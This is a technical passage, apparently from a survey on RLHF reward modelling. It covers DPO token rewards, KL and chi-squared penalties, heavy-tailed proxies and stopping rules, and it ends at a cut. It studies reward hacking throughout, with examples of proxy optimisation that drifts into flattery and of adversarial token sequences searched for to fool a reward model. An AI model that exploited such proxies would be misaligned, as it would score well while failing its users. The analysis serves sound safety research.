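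Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that people had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so the extra length probably doesn't explain the fall.

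They found a similar pattern in a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, where searching with two beams improved the results and using more made them worse. They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. That fits the theory, which equates likelihood with the reward the model has learned, not the true reward. But the experiment doesn't rule out that other problems with searching for the most likely text caused the decline.

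### What later work found about token rewards

Researchers have since used these log-ratios as rewards. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, describes how the tokens' log-ratios can serve as a dense reward for further training.

But the token values can change a lot during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared checkpoints from a DPO run with the final model. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit rewards moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens was still limited. In a separate run with explicitly learned token weights, the top 20% early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top 20% at the end. A token reward taken from an early checkpoint may therefore emphasise quite different tokens from one taken later.

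*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities generalise worse than those from a separate reward model, and attributes this to reliance on superficial token-level cues. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which guarantees only that some policy's log-ratio represents the right reward. Training on a limited set of comparisons may find another policy that fits them equally well.

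### Mistaking advantage for reward

The optimal advantage of an action is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, here without any penalty for leaving the reference policy. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, so it measures how far an action falls short of the best one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, suggest that people judge behaviour by its optimal advantage instead of by the reward collected. For example, a person may prefer a robot heading for the goal to one heading away from it, even if both have collected the same reward so far. If people do judge this way, a program that fits a "reward" to their preferences is actually learning the advantage.

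Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the advantage is the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. It also makes the problem easier, since the learner can pick the action with the highest immediate reward. The table shows four ways to split the score when only ab earns a point.

| Prefix | Next token | Paid at the end | Partial credit | DPO log-ratio | Advantage |
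|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| none | b | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −1 |
| a | a | 0 | −0.6 | −0.42 | −1 |
| a | b | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, ab is exactly 1 point ahead of each of the other responses. Knox and colleagues show that the two theories of human judgment coincide when transitions are deterministic and both episodes start in the same state and run to the end. These conditions usually hold when people compare two complete responses to one prompt. The theories differ if people compare unfinished responses, or single replies in a longer conversation.

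Knox and colleagues treat conversations with ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar systems as sequential tasks in which each reply is one action and the user then produces the next state. The developers of these systems learned a score for single replies and trained the model to maximise it one reply at a time, which amounts to a discount of 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, because rewards in a sequential task should normally be added up over the whole conversation. If the learned score is an advantage, the decision is justified, because picking the reply with the highest advantage is already optimal for the long run.

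This explanation requires raters to take into account how the rest of the conversation could go. Knox and colleagues rely on an earlier dataset of human preferences that the advantage-based model fitted better, and it is unclear how far that result carries over to chat. With a single prompt and a single response, there are no later turns, so the one-step description does not need this justification.

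Estimation errors can make the mistake serious. If people only compare segments of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison, so the data can't determine that constant, which matters a great deal in tasks of varying length. In the gridworlds that Knox and colleagues studied, a learner could avoid finishing if a loop had a positive total reward, and would hurry to finish if every loop had a negative one. Text has no loops, but an error of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 points over 300 tokens. Comparing complete responses of different lengths reduces this problem, because the constant then affects the comparisons.

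### Splitting a score by attention

Chan and colleagues split the score using attention weights that the reward model already computes. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a transformer processes a later one. The researchers take the weights from the model's last layer at the point where it predicts the score, average them over the layer's attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. If a response scores 5 and a token has a weight of 0.2, the token receives 1 point. The method can also distribute only part of the score this way and give the rest at the end.

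One argument for splitting a response's reward over its tokens is that the split is potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimum. The proof has a gap. A potential must be a fixed number for each prefix, but the one used in the proof depends on how the model completes the text. It also equals the full score at the end of the response, when it should be 0. The split still leaves the expected return unchanged, because the token rewards for each response add up to its original score.

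But rewards split by attention aren't ordinary token-level rewards, because the same token after the same prefix can receive different amounts depending on what comes later. This can mislead an algorithm like PPO, which credits each token only with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. Suppose ab scores 1 and all the attention falls on its first token, while aa scores 0.8 and all the attention falls on its second. After an a, writing another a receives 0.8, while writing b receives nothing because the whole score was assigned to the first token. The algorithm would therefore learn to write aa, the worse response. Giving half the score at the end and splitting the rest by attention only narrows the gap, to 0.8 against 0.5. Real attention weights are probably seldom this lopsided, but making the token rewards add up to the response's score doesn't by itself rule the problem out.

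### The same optimum doesn't mean the same training

Abel and colleagues distinguish a reward that defines a task from the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it, and their theorems cover only the first. Shaping with a fixed potential affects only how the agent learns the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential as the initial Q-value estimate.

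In the four-response example, two splits of the same reward can lead to different models after a single episode. Suppose the model writes aa and then takes a simple policy-gradient step, which makes each token more or less likely according to the rewards from that token on. If the score arrives only at the end, every reward is 0 and the model doesn't change. With the partial-credit split, the second a gets a reward of −0.6. If each prefix has its own adjustable logits, a step of size 1 then raises the probability of writing b after an a from 0.30 to 0.38. Averaged over all episodes, the two splits would give the same update, because the expected return is the same function of the weights. In practice, updates are computed from a sample of episodes, so the split affects how noisy they are.

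In small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned much faster with the advantage as its reward than with the true reward. It also learned faster with an advantage estimated from 100,000 synthetic preferences. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, without any reinforcement learning, did better still.

Chan and colleagues compared their attention-based split with a reward at the end and with an even split over all tokens, using PPO each time. On positive film reviews written by GPT-2, the attention-based split reached the best score of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. These are the average rewards during training:

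| Task | Attention split | Paid at the end | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

The difference for summaries is within the margin of error. When the film reviews were forced to be longer, training with a single reward at the end often became unstable, while even the uniform split stayed stable. The experiments didn't include an extensive search for the best training settings, so better tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

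On the film reviews, the attention-based split also seemed to settle at a higher reward. The split doesn't change the optimum, but training a neural network can get stuck at different local optima. Developers also often stop training before it settles, and then the split can determine which model they get. If the reward is an imperfect proxy, increasing it faster doesn't necessarily make the model better. Chan and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation than with ordinary training, but they say they didn't explore this fully and warn that a method that maximises the reward better could make reward hacking worse.

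## Does a penalty on each token control the whole response?

Developers usually penalise a language model token by token for moving away from its reference policy. With the usual measure, KL divergence, the token penalties add up to exactly the penalty for the whole response. The chi-squared divergence for the whole response, however, can be thousands of times the sum over its tokens. The difference matters because the best-known guarantee against reward hacking uses chi-squared divergence, while a policy with a tiny KL divergence can still make a huge gain on a flawed proxy.

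### KL divergence adds up

For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio compares how likely the two models are to write $y$. The divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm over the trained model's responses, measured in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

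Both probabilities are products along the path to $y$, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. At a given prefix $s_t$, the average of the next term is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Hence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

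This is the chain rule for KL divergence. To check it, let the reference policy be the model from the four-response example, and suppose training changes two of its three probabilities.

| Prefix | Reference probability of a | Trained probability of a | How often the trained model gets there | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.429 |
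| b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum of the KL column is $0.092 + 0.8 \times 0.192$, or about 0.245. Calculating the divergence directly from the four response probabilities gives the same number.

The weights have to come from the trained model. The reference model starts with "a" only 60% of the time, so weighting by its text would give 0.207, which is too low. A developer who wants the response-level penalty therefore has to measure the token divergences on text that the current model writes, not on stored text from the reference model.

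### Chi-squared divergence multiplies

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios. If the tokens are independent of one another, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so

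$$1 + \chi^2_{\text{response}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 + \chi^2_t\right)$$

Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely words, and training raises the probability of one of them from 0.50 to 0.55. Each token then has a KL divergence of about 0.005 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence grows to about 5 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is $1.01^{1000} - 1$, or about 21,000.

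Because tokens in real text depend on one another, we have to compute the chi-squared divergence backwards from the end of the response. For each prefix, $1 + \chi^2$ is the sum, over possible next tokens, of $\pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the value of $1 + \chi^2$ at the prefix extended by that token. In the table's example, the response has a chi-squared divergence of 0.624, while the weighted sum of the last column is 0.510.

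If the chi-squared divergence of the next token is at most $c$ at every prefix, the chi-squared divergence of a $T$-token response is at most $(1+c)^T - 1$. A limit on the expected sum of the per-token divergences is much weaker. Suppose the reference model starts a three-token phrase with probability $10^{-6}$ and continues it with probability $10^{-3}$ at each of the next two tokens. The trained model starts the phrase once in 1,000 responses and always completes it. The expected sum of the per-token chi-squared divergences is about 3 and the KL divergence of the response is only 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence of the response is about a million.

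Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate for long responses. In the 1,000-token example, a typical response has a ratio of about $e^5$, or 150, while the average ratio is 21,000. About half of that average comes from roughly one response in a thousand, so an estimate from a few hundred samples will usually be far too low.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to limit what an imperfect proxy can do. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works well on behaviour they have seen. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1, and let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average of $R$ over state-action pairs drawn from it. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the pairs that the reference policy visits:

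$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same pairs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A reward model that fits well on the reference policy's behaviour meets the condition, because if its mean squared error there is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

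Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

To prove it, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come with a gain in true reward.

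For example, if $r = 0.8$ and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the second term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1 standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but with a proxy gain of 0.5, the true reward could fall by up to 0.125.

This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the right-hand side of the inequality rises above zero, the true return has gone up. But for every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which the right-hand side is never positive, even though some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards.

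### Small changes at every step

The theorem uses the distance between occupancy measures. The RLHF penalty instead uses the distance between action distributions, which are the probabilities of the next action in the states that the trained policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general MDPs a penalty on action distributions can't give a comparable guarantee. Their Theorem A.5 covers every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and every increasing function of the average divergence per step. For each such penalty, there is an MDP and an r-correlated proxy for which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

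In the counterexample, small changes at each step accumulate. Under the reference policy, a robot in a good room moves to a bad room with probability 0.01 at each step and never comes back. The proxy rewards the bad room, while the true reward penalises it. Two more rooms, where the rewards agree, make the overall correlation positive. With a discount of 0.99, the robot spends equal time in the good and bad rooms. If it moves with probability 0.02 instead, the bad room's share rises to 67%, although the action distributions in the good room differ by only 0.004 nats.

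Every transition in this construction is deterministic, so the same thing can happen in a tree of tokens. The rooms become a response that starts in plain prose and, at each token, may switch permanently to flattery. The theorem depends on the penalty being an average over steps. In the example, an episode that starts in the good room has an average divergence of 0.0013, which shrinks towards zero if we lower the switching probabilities and lengthen the episode to match. The sum over the episode stays at about 0.13. RLHF normally sums the penalty over the tokens of a response, and the proof doesn't cover that case. It does apply if a developer divides the sum by the length of the response.

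Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that it makes no difference in ordinary RLHF whether the penalty is on actions or occupancies. In the response-level bandit, the probability of a state-action pair is the prompt's probability times the response's probability given the prompt. The prompt's probability cancels in the ratio, so the two penalties are equal for every f-divergence. For the token-level MDP, they prove equality only for KL divergence, using infinite discounted episodes and summing the token penalties rather than averaging them.

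That result doesn't extend to chi-squared divergence. These are the values for the 1,000-token example, with no discounting and the occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1:

| What the divergence compares | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| next-token distributions, summed over tokens | 5.0 | 10 |
| token-level occupancy measures | 2.5 | 2,100 |
| distributions over whole responses | 5.0 | 21,000 |

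The occupancy measure contains prefixes of every length, so its divergence averages over long prefixes and short ones, where the models have hardly diverged. This averaging halves the KL divergence and cuts the chi-squared divergence to a tenth. "Chi-squared regularisation" of a language model can therefore mean three quite different penalties.

### What the experiments compared

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and RLHF. They trained with five random seeds for each setting and reported the median true reward at the best penalty strength. In the RLHF environment, the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. They treated the RLHF environment as a bandit, with one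 ratio for each response.

| Penalty | RLHF | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, action distributions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| chi-squared, action distributions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | not tested | −48.9 |
| chi-squared, state-action occupancy | not tested | −47.6 |
| reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

In insulin dosing, penalizing occupancies worked much better than penalizing action distributions. Penalties on action distributions left the policy slightly worse than the reference policy, while penalties on occupancies brought its score close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence hardly mattered.

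The RLHF results only compare KL with chi-squared, because actions and occupancies do not differ in the bandit. The medians differ by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Consistency across seeds is better evidence for chi-squared. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, the five chi-squared runs each won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the proxy.

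### The correlation depends on the framing

Laidlaw and colleagues define correlation over state-action pairs, so its value depends on what counts as an action. The following calculation isn't in their paper. If the proxy and true rewards are independent across the reference policy's responses, each with mean 1 and variance 1, then the proxy contains no information about the true reward. Their correlation is 0 in the bandit version, where each whole response is one action.

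Now let every response have 100 tokens and let both rewards arrive at the last one. In the token-level MDP, 99% of the state-action pairs have a reward of 0 under both functions. Each reward has a mean of 0.01 over all pairs. The average of their product is also 0.01, so their covariance is $0.01 - 0.01^2 = 0.0099$. The average square of each reward is 0.02, so each variance is $0.02 - 0.01^2 = 0.0199$. The correlation is

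$$\frac{0.0099}{0.0199} \approx 0.50$$

All of this correlation comes from the timing. Both rewards are zero in the same places and usually positive in the same place, so knowing one helps predict the other.

The effect can also make a good proxy look bad. If the proxy is the true reward minus 2, the two rank all policies identically and have a correlation of 1 in the bandit. But at the last token the true reward averages 1 and the proxy averages −1, and the token-level correlation drops to 0.005.

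Centring the rewards fixes both cases. For each reward, we subtract its average under the reference policy from its value at the last token. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the order of policies stays the same, and it makes the token-level correlation equal to the response-level one. Centring works when the whole reward comes at the last token, but splitting a reward over earlier tokens can change the correlation again, even if every response keeps its total.

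Theorem 5.1 remains true for the uncentred pair, but it can't be used to guarantee any improvement. The proxy gain, in token-level standard deviations, is at most 0.071 times the square root of the response-level chi-squared divergence. The penalty term is at least 0.087 times the same square root, so the right-hand side of the bound is negative for every policy that changes the distribution of responses. With a response-level chi-squared divergence of 1, for instance, the bound allows the average true score to fall by at least 0.45, even if the proxy score rises as much as possible.

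The bandit gives a stronger guarantee even with centred rewards. If we convert the token-level bound into units of whole responses, it replaces the response's chi-squared divergence with a sum of the divergences between prefixes ending at each position. The last term of this sum is the response's own divergence and the others can't be negative, so the token-level penalty is never smaller than the bandit's. In the 1,000-token example, the sum is about 2.1 million instead of 21,000, which makes the square root ten times as large.

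### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, looked for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They solved the inner problem exactly. Let $g$ be the proxy gain in standard deviations. The true gain, in the same units, is then at least

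$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, this bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8, where Theorem 5.1 guarantees 0.5. But a little algebra shows that both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new bound guarantees a larger improvement for policies that Theorem 5.1 already certified, but it doesn't certify any others, so it doesn't help with the uncentred token-level example either.

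Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. Outside RLHF, that method estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The network received only a few updates in each round of training, so its estimates were poor and the policy still visited states that the reference policy never did. Training the network for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return.

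In the environments they tested, which again included RLHF, their method had the best worst-case return. This is a weak argument for using it, because worst-case return is what the method optimises. They also point out that the earlier experiments chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. Their own method still needs a value for $r$, and they describe no principled way to choose one.

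### When a tiny KL divergence permits a huge score

A KL penalty on each token controls the KL divergence of the whole response. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting this divergence may not control the score if the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose the reference model's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A developer could train the model to replace 1% of its responses with ones that score above 1,000, or 0.001% with ones that score above a million. Either change adds at least 10 to the average score. The table also shows the penalty if the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, in which case the scores wouldn't be heavy-tailed.

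| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for a gain of a given size keeps falling as the model shifts toward rarer and more extreme responses, but with the exponential tail it doesn't fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as we like. For light tails, a small divergence allows only a small change in the mean.

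Theorem 3 applies this to language models using the model of fine-tuning described earlier, called a *deterministic-transition MDP with Markovian returns*. If the reference policy's returns in such an MDP are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average return and arbitrarily small expected KL divergence per state.

The proof multiplies the probability of every episode with a return above the threshold by one factor and the probability of every other episode by another. Episodes with the same return keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of episodes equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of returns. The last step is to find a policy that produces the new distribution of episodes. Such a policy exists because the environment is deterministic, which means the probability of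 an episode depends only on the policy's choices. If transitions were random, a policy generally couldn't make high-return episodes more likely without also changing the relative probabilities of other episodes.

For text, this last step needs no further argument, because a token policy can produce any distribution of responses. By the chain rule, the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence over whole responses, so it is also small, and this failure of KL penalties occurs in both framings.

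A policy with a high proxy score and a tiny divergence from the reference policy may not improve the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence keeps its average close to the reference policy's, even as the proxy score goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They claim only that the penalty doesn't exclude such policies, not that training will find them.

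Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and both are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit, as long as the true reward is unbounded. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. When the error is independent, this splits into a factor for the error and a factor for the true reward, so the second factor favours good responses whatever the error is. An optimal policy exists at every penalty strength $\beta$ only if the tails are thinner than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it.

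### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Strictly speaking, the scores can't be heavy-tailed, because a model with a maximum length can write only finitely many strings, so there is a highest score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call scores effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality also implies that the average score can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats then allows a change of at most 0.1. At 5 nats, the bound is about 1.58, which adds no information because the average can't change by more than 1 anyway.

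They examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also used a search method from work on jailbreaks to find token sequences that Starling rates highly.

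The best sequence Kwa and colleagues found was too improbable under Llama to be worth using. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is evidence against effectively heavy tails in one reward model from before 2025. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger method would find sequences that exploit the reward model more effectively.

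### Penalties that react to large ratios

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence grew as the KL divergence shrank. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, no policy can raise the average score by more than the reference policy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, provided that standard deviation is finite. If scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and raising the probability of exceeding $t$ to $10/t$ gives a chi-squared divergence of about $100/\sqrt{t}$. The gain of 10 again requires less divergence at higher thresholds, so even a chi-squared penalty fails to limit the gain for tails this heavy.

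*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds chi-squared divergence to training on a fixed set of comparisons, as in DPO, to make it less sensitive to overoptimisation. The policy's implied reward then contains both DPO's log-ratio and the ratio itself, which is a product over all the tokens in the response. A token's effect on the implied reward therefore depends on how far the rest of the response has moved from the reference policy.

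Taking a logarithm makes the numbers manageable again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order that approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1. The divergence of order 2 is $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, which adds up over independent tokens. For the 1,000-token response it is about 9.95. A cap at 9.95 allows the same policies as a cap of 21,000 on chi-squared divergence, so the logarithm doesn't weaken a cap. However, it makes a penalty grow more slowly.

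Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for reward distributions whose tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scaling, for some positive $\theta$. This includes many heavy-tailed distributions but not those with power-law tails such as $1/t^3$. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer than a KL penalty did to the reward the researchers used as the standard.

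## How far can an imperfect reward be optimised, and does the framing change the answer?

A penalty limits how far training moves a model from its reference policy. Another option is to optimise the proxy without a penalty and stop before the true return can fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point from the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The rule is valid in both framings, but the angle differs between them. Because a language model has so many possible responses, even a tiny angle allows complete failure.

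### Following the proxy uphill

The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies. A reward gives a direction in which expected return rises steadily. Part of that direction may point out of the space that the polytope lies in. Potential-based shaping can change that part without affecting how policies are ranked, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projecting each reward onto that space. The angle between two projected rewards is 0 exactly when both rewards give the same ranking of all policies.

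Suppose training follows steepest ascent, the path with the largest proxy gain per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the projected proxy, and the true return rises as long as the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

The pass/fail maths grader is an example of this if it deducts 0.2 for length. The wrong, bare and explained answers then have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 0.8, while their true rewards are still 0, 1 and 3. With three responses, the polytope is a triangle.

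| Point on the path | Wrong | Bare | Explained | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| edge of the triangle | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first the model replaces wrong answers with correct ones, both explained and bare. Once no wrong answers are left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing explained answers with bare ones.

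The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path, because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues therefore expect the true return to be more likely to fall late in training than early.

### When to stop

Suppose we know only that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most $\theta$. If a change of policy makes an angle $\varphi$ with the projected proxy and $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90 degrees, the true return must rise. If the sum is above 90 degrees, some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy falls. Theorem 1 states the second case as

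$$\frac{J_2(\pi') - J_2(\pi)}{\|d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\|} < \sin\theta \, \|MR_2\|$$

where $J_2$ is the proxy return, $M$ is the projection and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary length. The rule is to stop before the first step for which this inequality holds. On a steepest-ascent path, that gives the policy with the best worst-case return over all true rewards of a fixed size within the angle $\theta$.

In the maths example, the two rewards are 52 degrees apart, and the second part of the path is at 79 degrees to the proxy. The rule therefore stops optimisation at the edge of the triangle, where the true return is highest.

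But the rule has to allow for every reward within 52 degrees. One of them assigns the three answers values of 0, 3 and 1. If that were the true reward, stopping at the edge would yield 2.11, while continuing would yield 3. The rule also needs a correct limit on the angle. If the assumed $\theta$ is too small, the true return can fall as far as it would without any rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, randomly generated MDPs and small trees. They sampled pairs of rewards, built a series of proxies between the two, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return rose and then fell. The drops tended to be larger for proxies at a wider angle from the true reward. This percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often language models would show this pattern.

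The stopping rule prevented every drop, but at a high price. These are the shares of true reward lost by stopping early, when the optimiser used an entropy bonus that it gradually weakened:

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| random MDPs | 10% | 0.1% |
| trees | 20% | 10% |
| gridworlds | 29% | 21% |
| gridworlds with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| gridworlds with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

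The trees only partly resemble the tree of tokens. They branched in two at every node and were at most nine levels deep, and half of their leaves led back to the root.

### An angle over mostly gibberish

In the response-level bandit, the polytope is a simplex with one corner per response. For a single prompt with $N$ possible responses, projecting a reward just means subtracting its average over all of them. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are these averages, then

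$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_y (R_1(y) - m_1)(R_2(y) - m_2)}{\sqrt{\sum_y (R_1(y) - m_1)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_y (R_2(y) - m_2)^2}}$$

The angle between the two rewards measures their correlation when every possible response counts equally. Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, so the angle mostly reflects how the rewards score gibberish.

Suppose both rewards give 0 to gibberish. Half of the sensible responses have a true reward of 4 and a proxy score of 5, and the other half have a true reward of 5 and a proxy score of 4. The cosine is about $20/20.5$, so the angle is only 13 degrees, although the proxy reverses every strict preference among sensible responses. Under a reference policy that writes both kinds of sensible response equally often and nothing else, the correlation is −1. The stopping rule still works here. If training starts from random tokens, the rule stops it once the model writes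 only sensible text. But a pretrained model can already do that, and if training starts from such a model, the rule allows no further training on the proxy.

Optimising the proxy can fail completely even when the angle is much smaller. Suppose a prompt has a million correct responses, and the true reward is 1 for each of them and 0 for every other response. The proxy is the same except that it gives 1.01 to one wrong response. The angle between the two rewards is about 0.06 degrees, yet the policy that maximises the proxy always writes that wrong response.

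The rule would forbid that last step, but it would also forbid useful ones. Switching a model from always giving one wrong answer, which scores 0, to always giving one particular correct answer raises the proxy return by 1 over a distance of $\sqrt 2$. Because the projected proxy has a length of about 1,000, the inequality allows this switch only if $\theta$ is at most 0.04 degrees. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the million correct responses is much closer to the uniform starting point, so the rule easily allows a move to it.

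### The same two rewards at two angles

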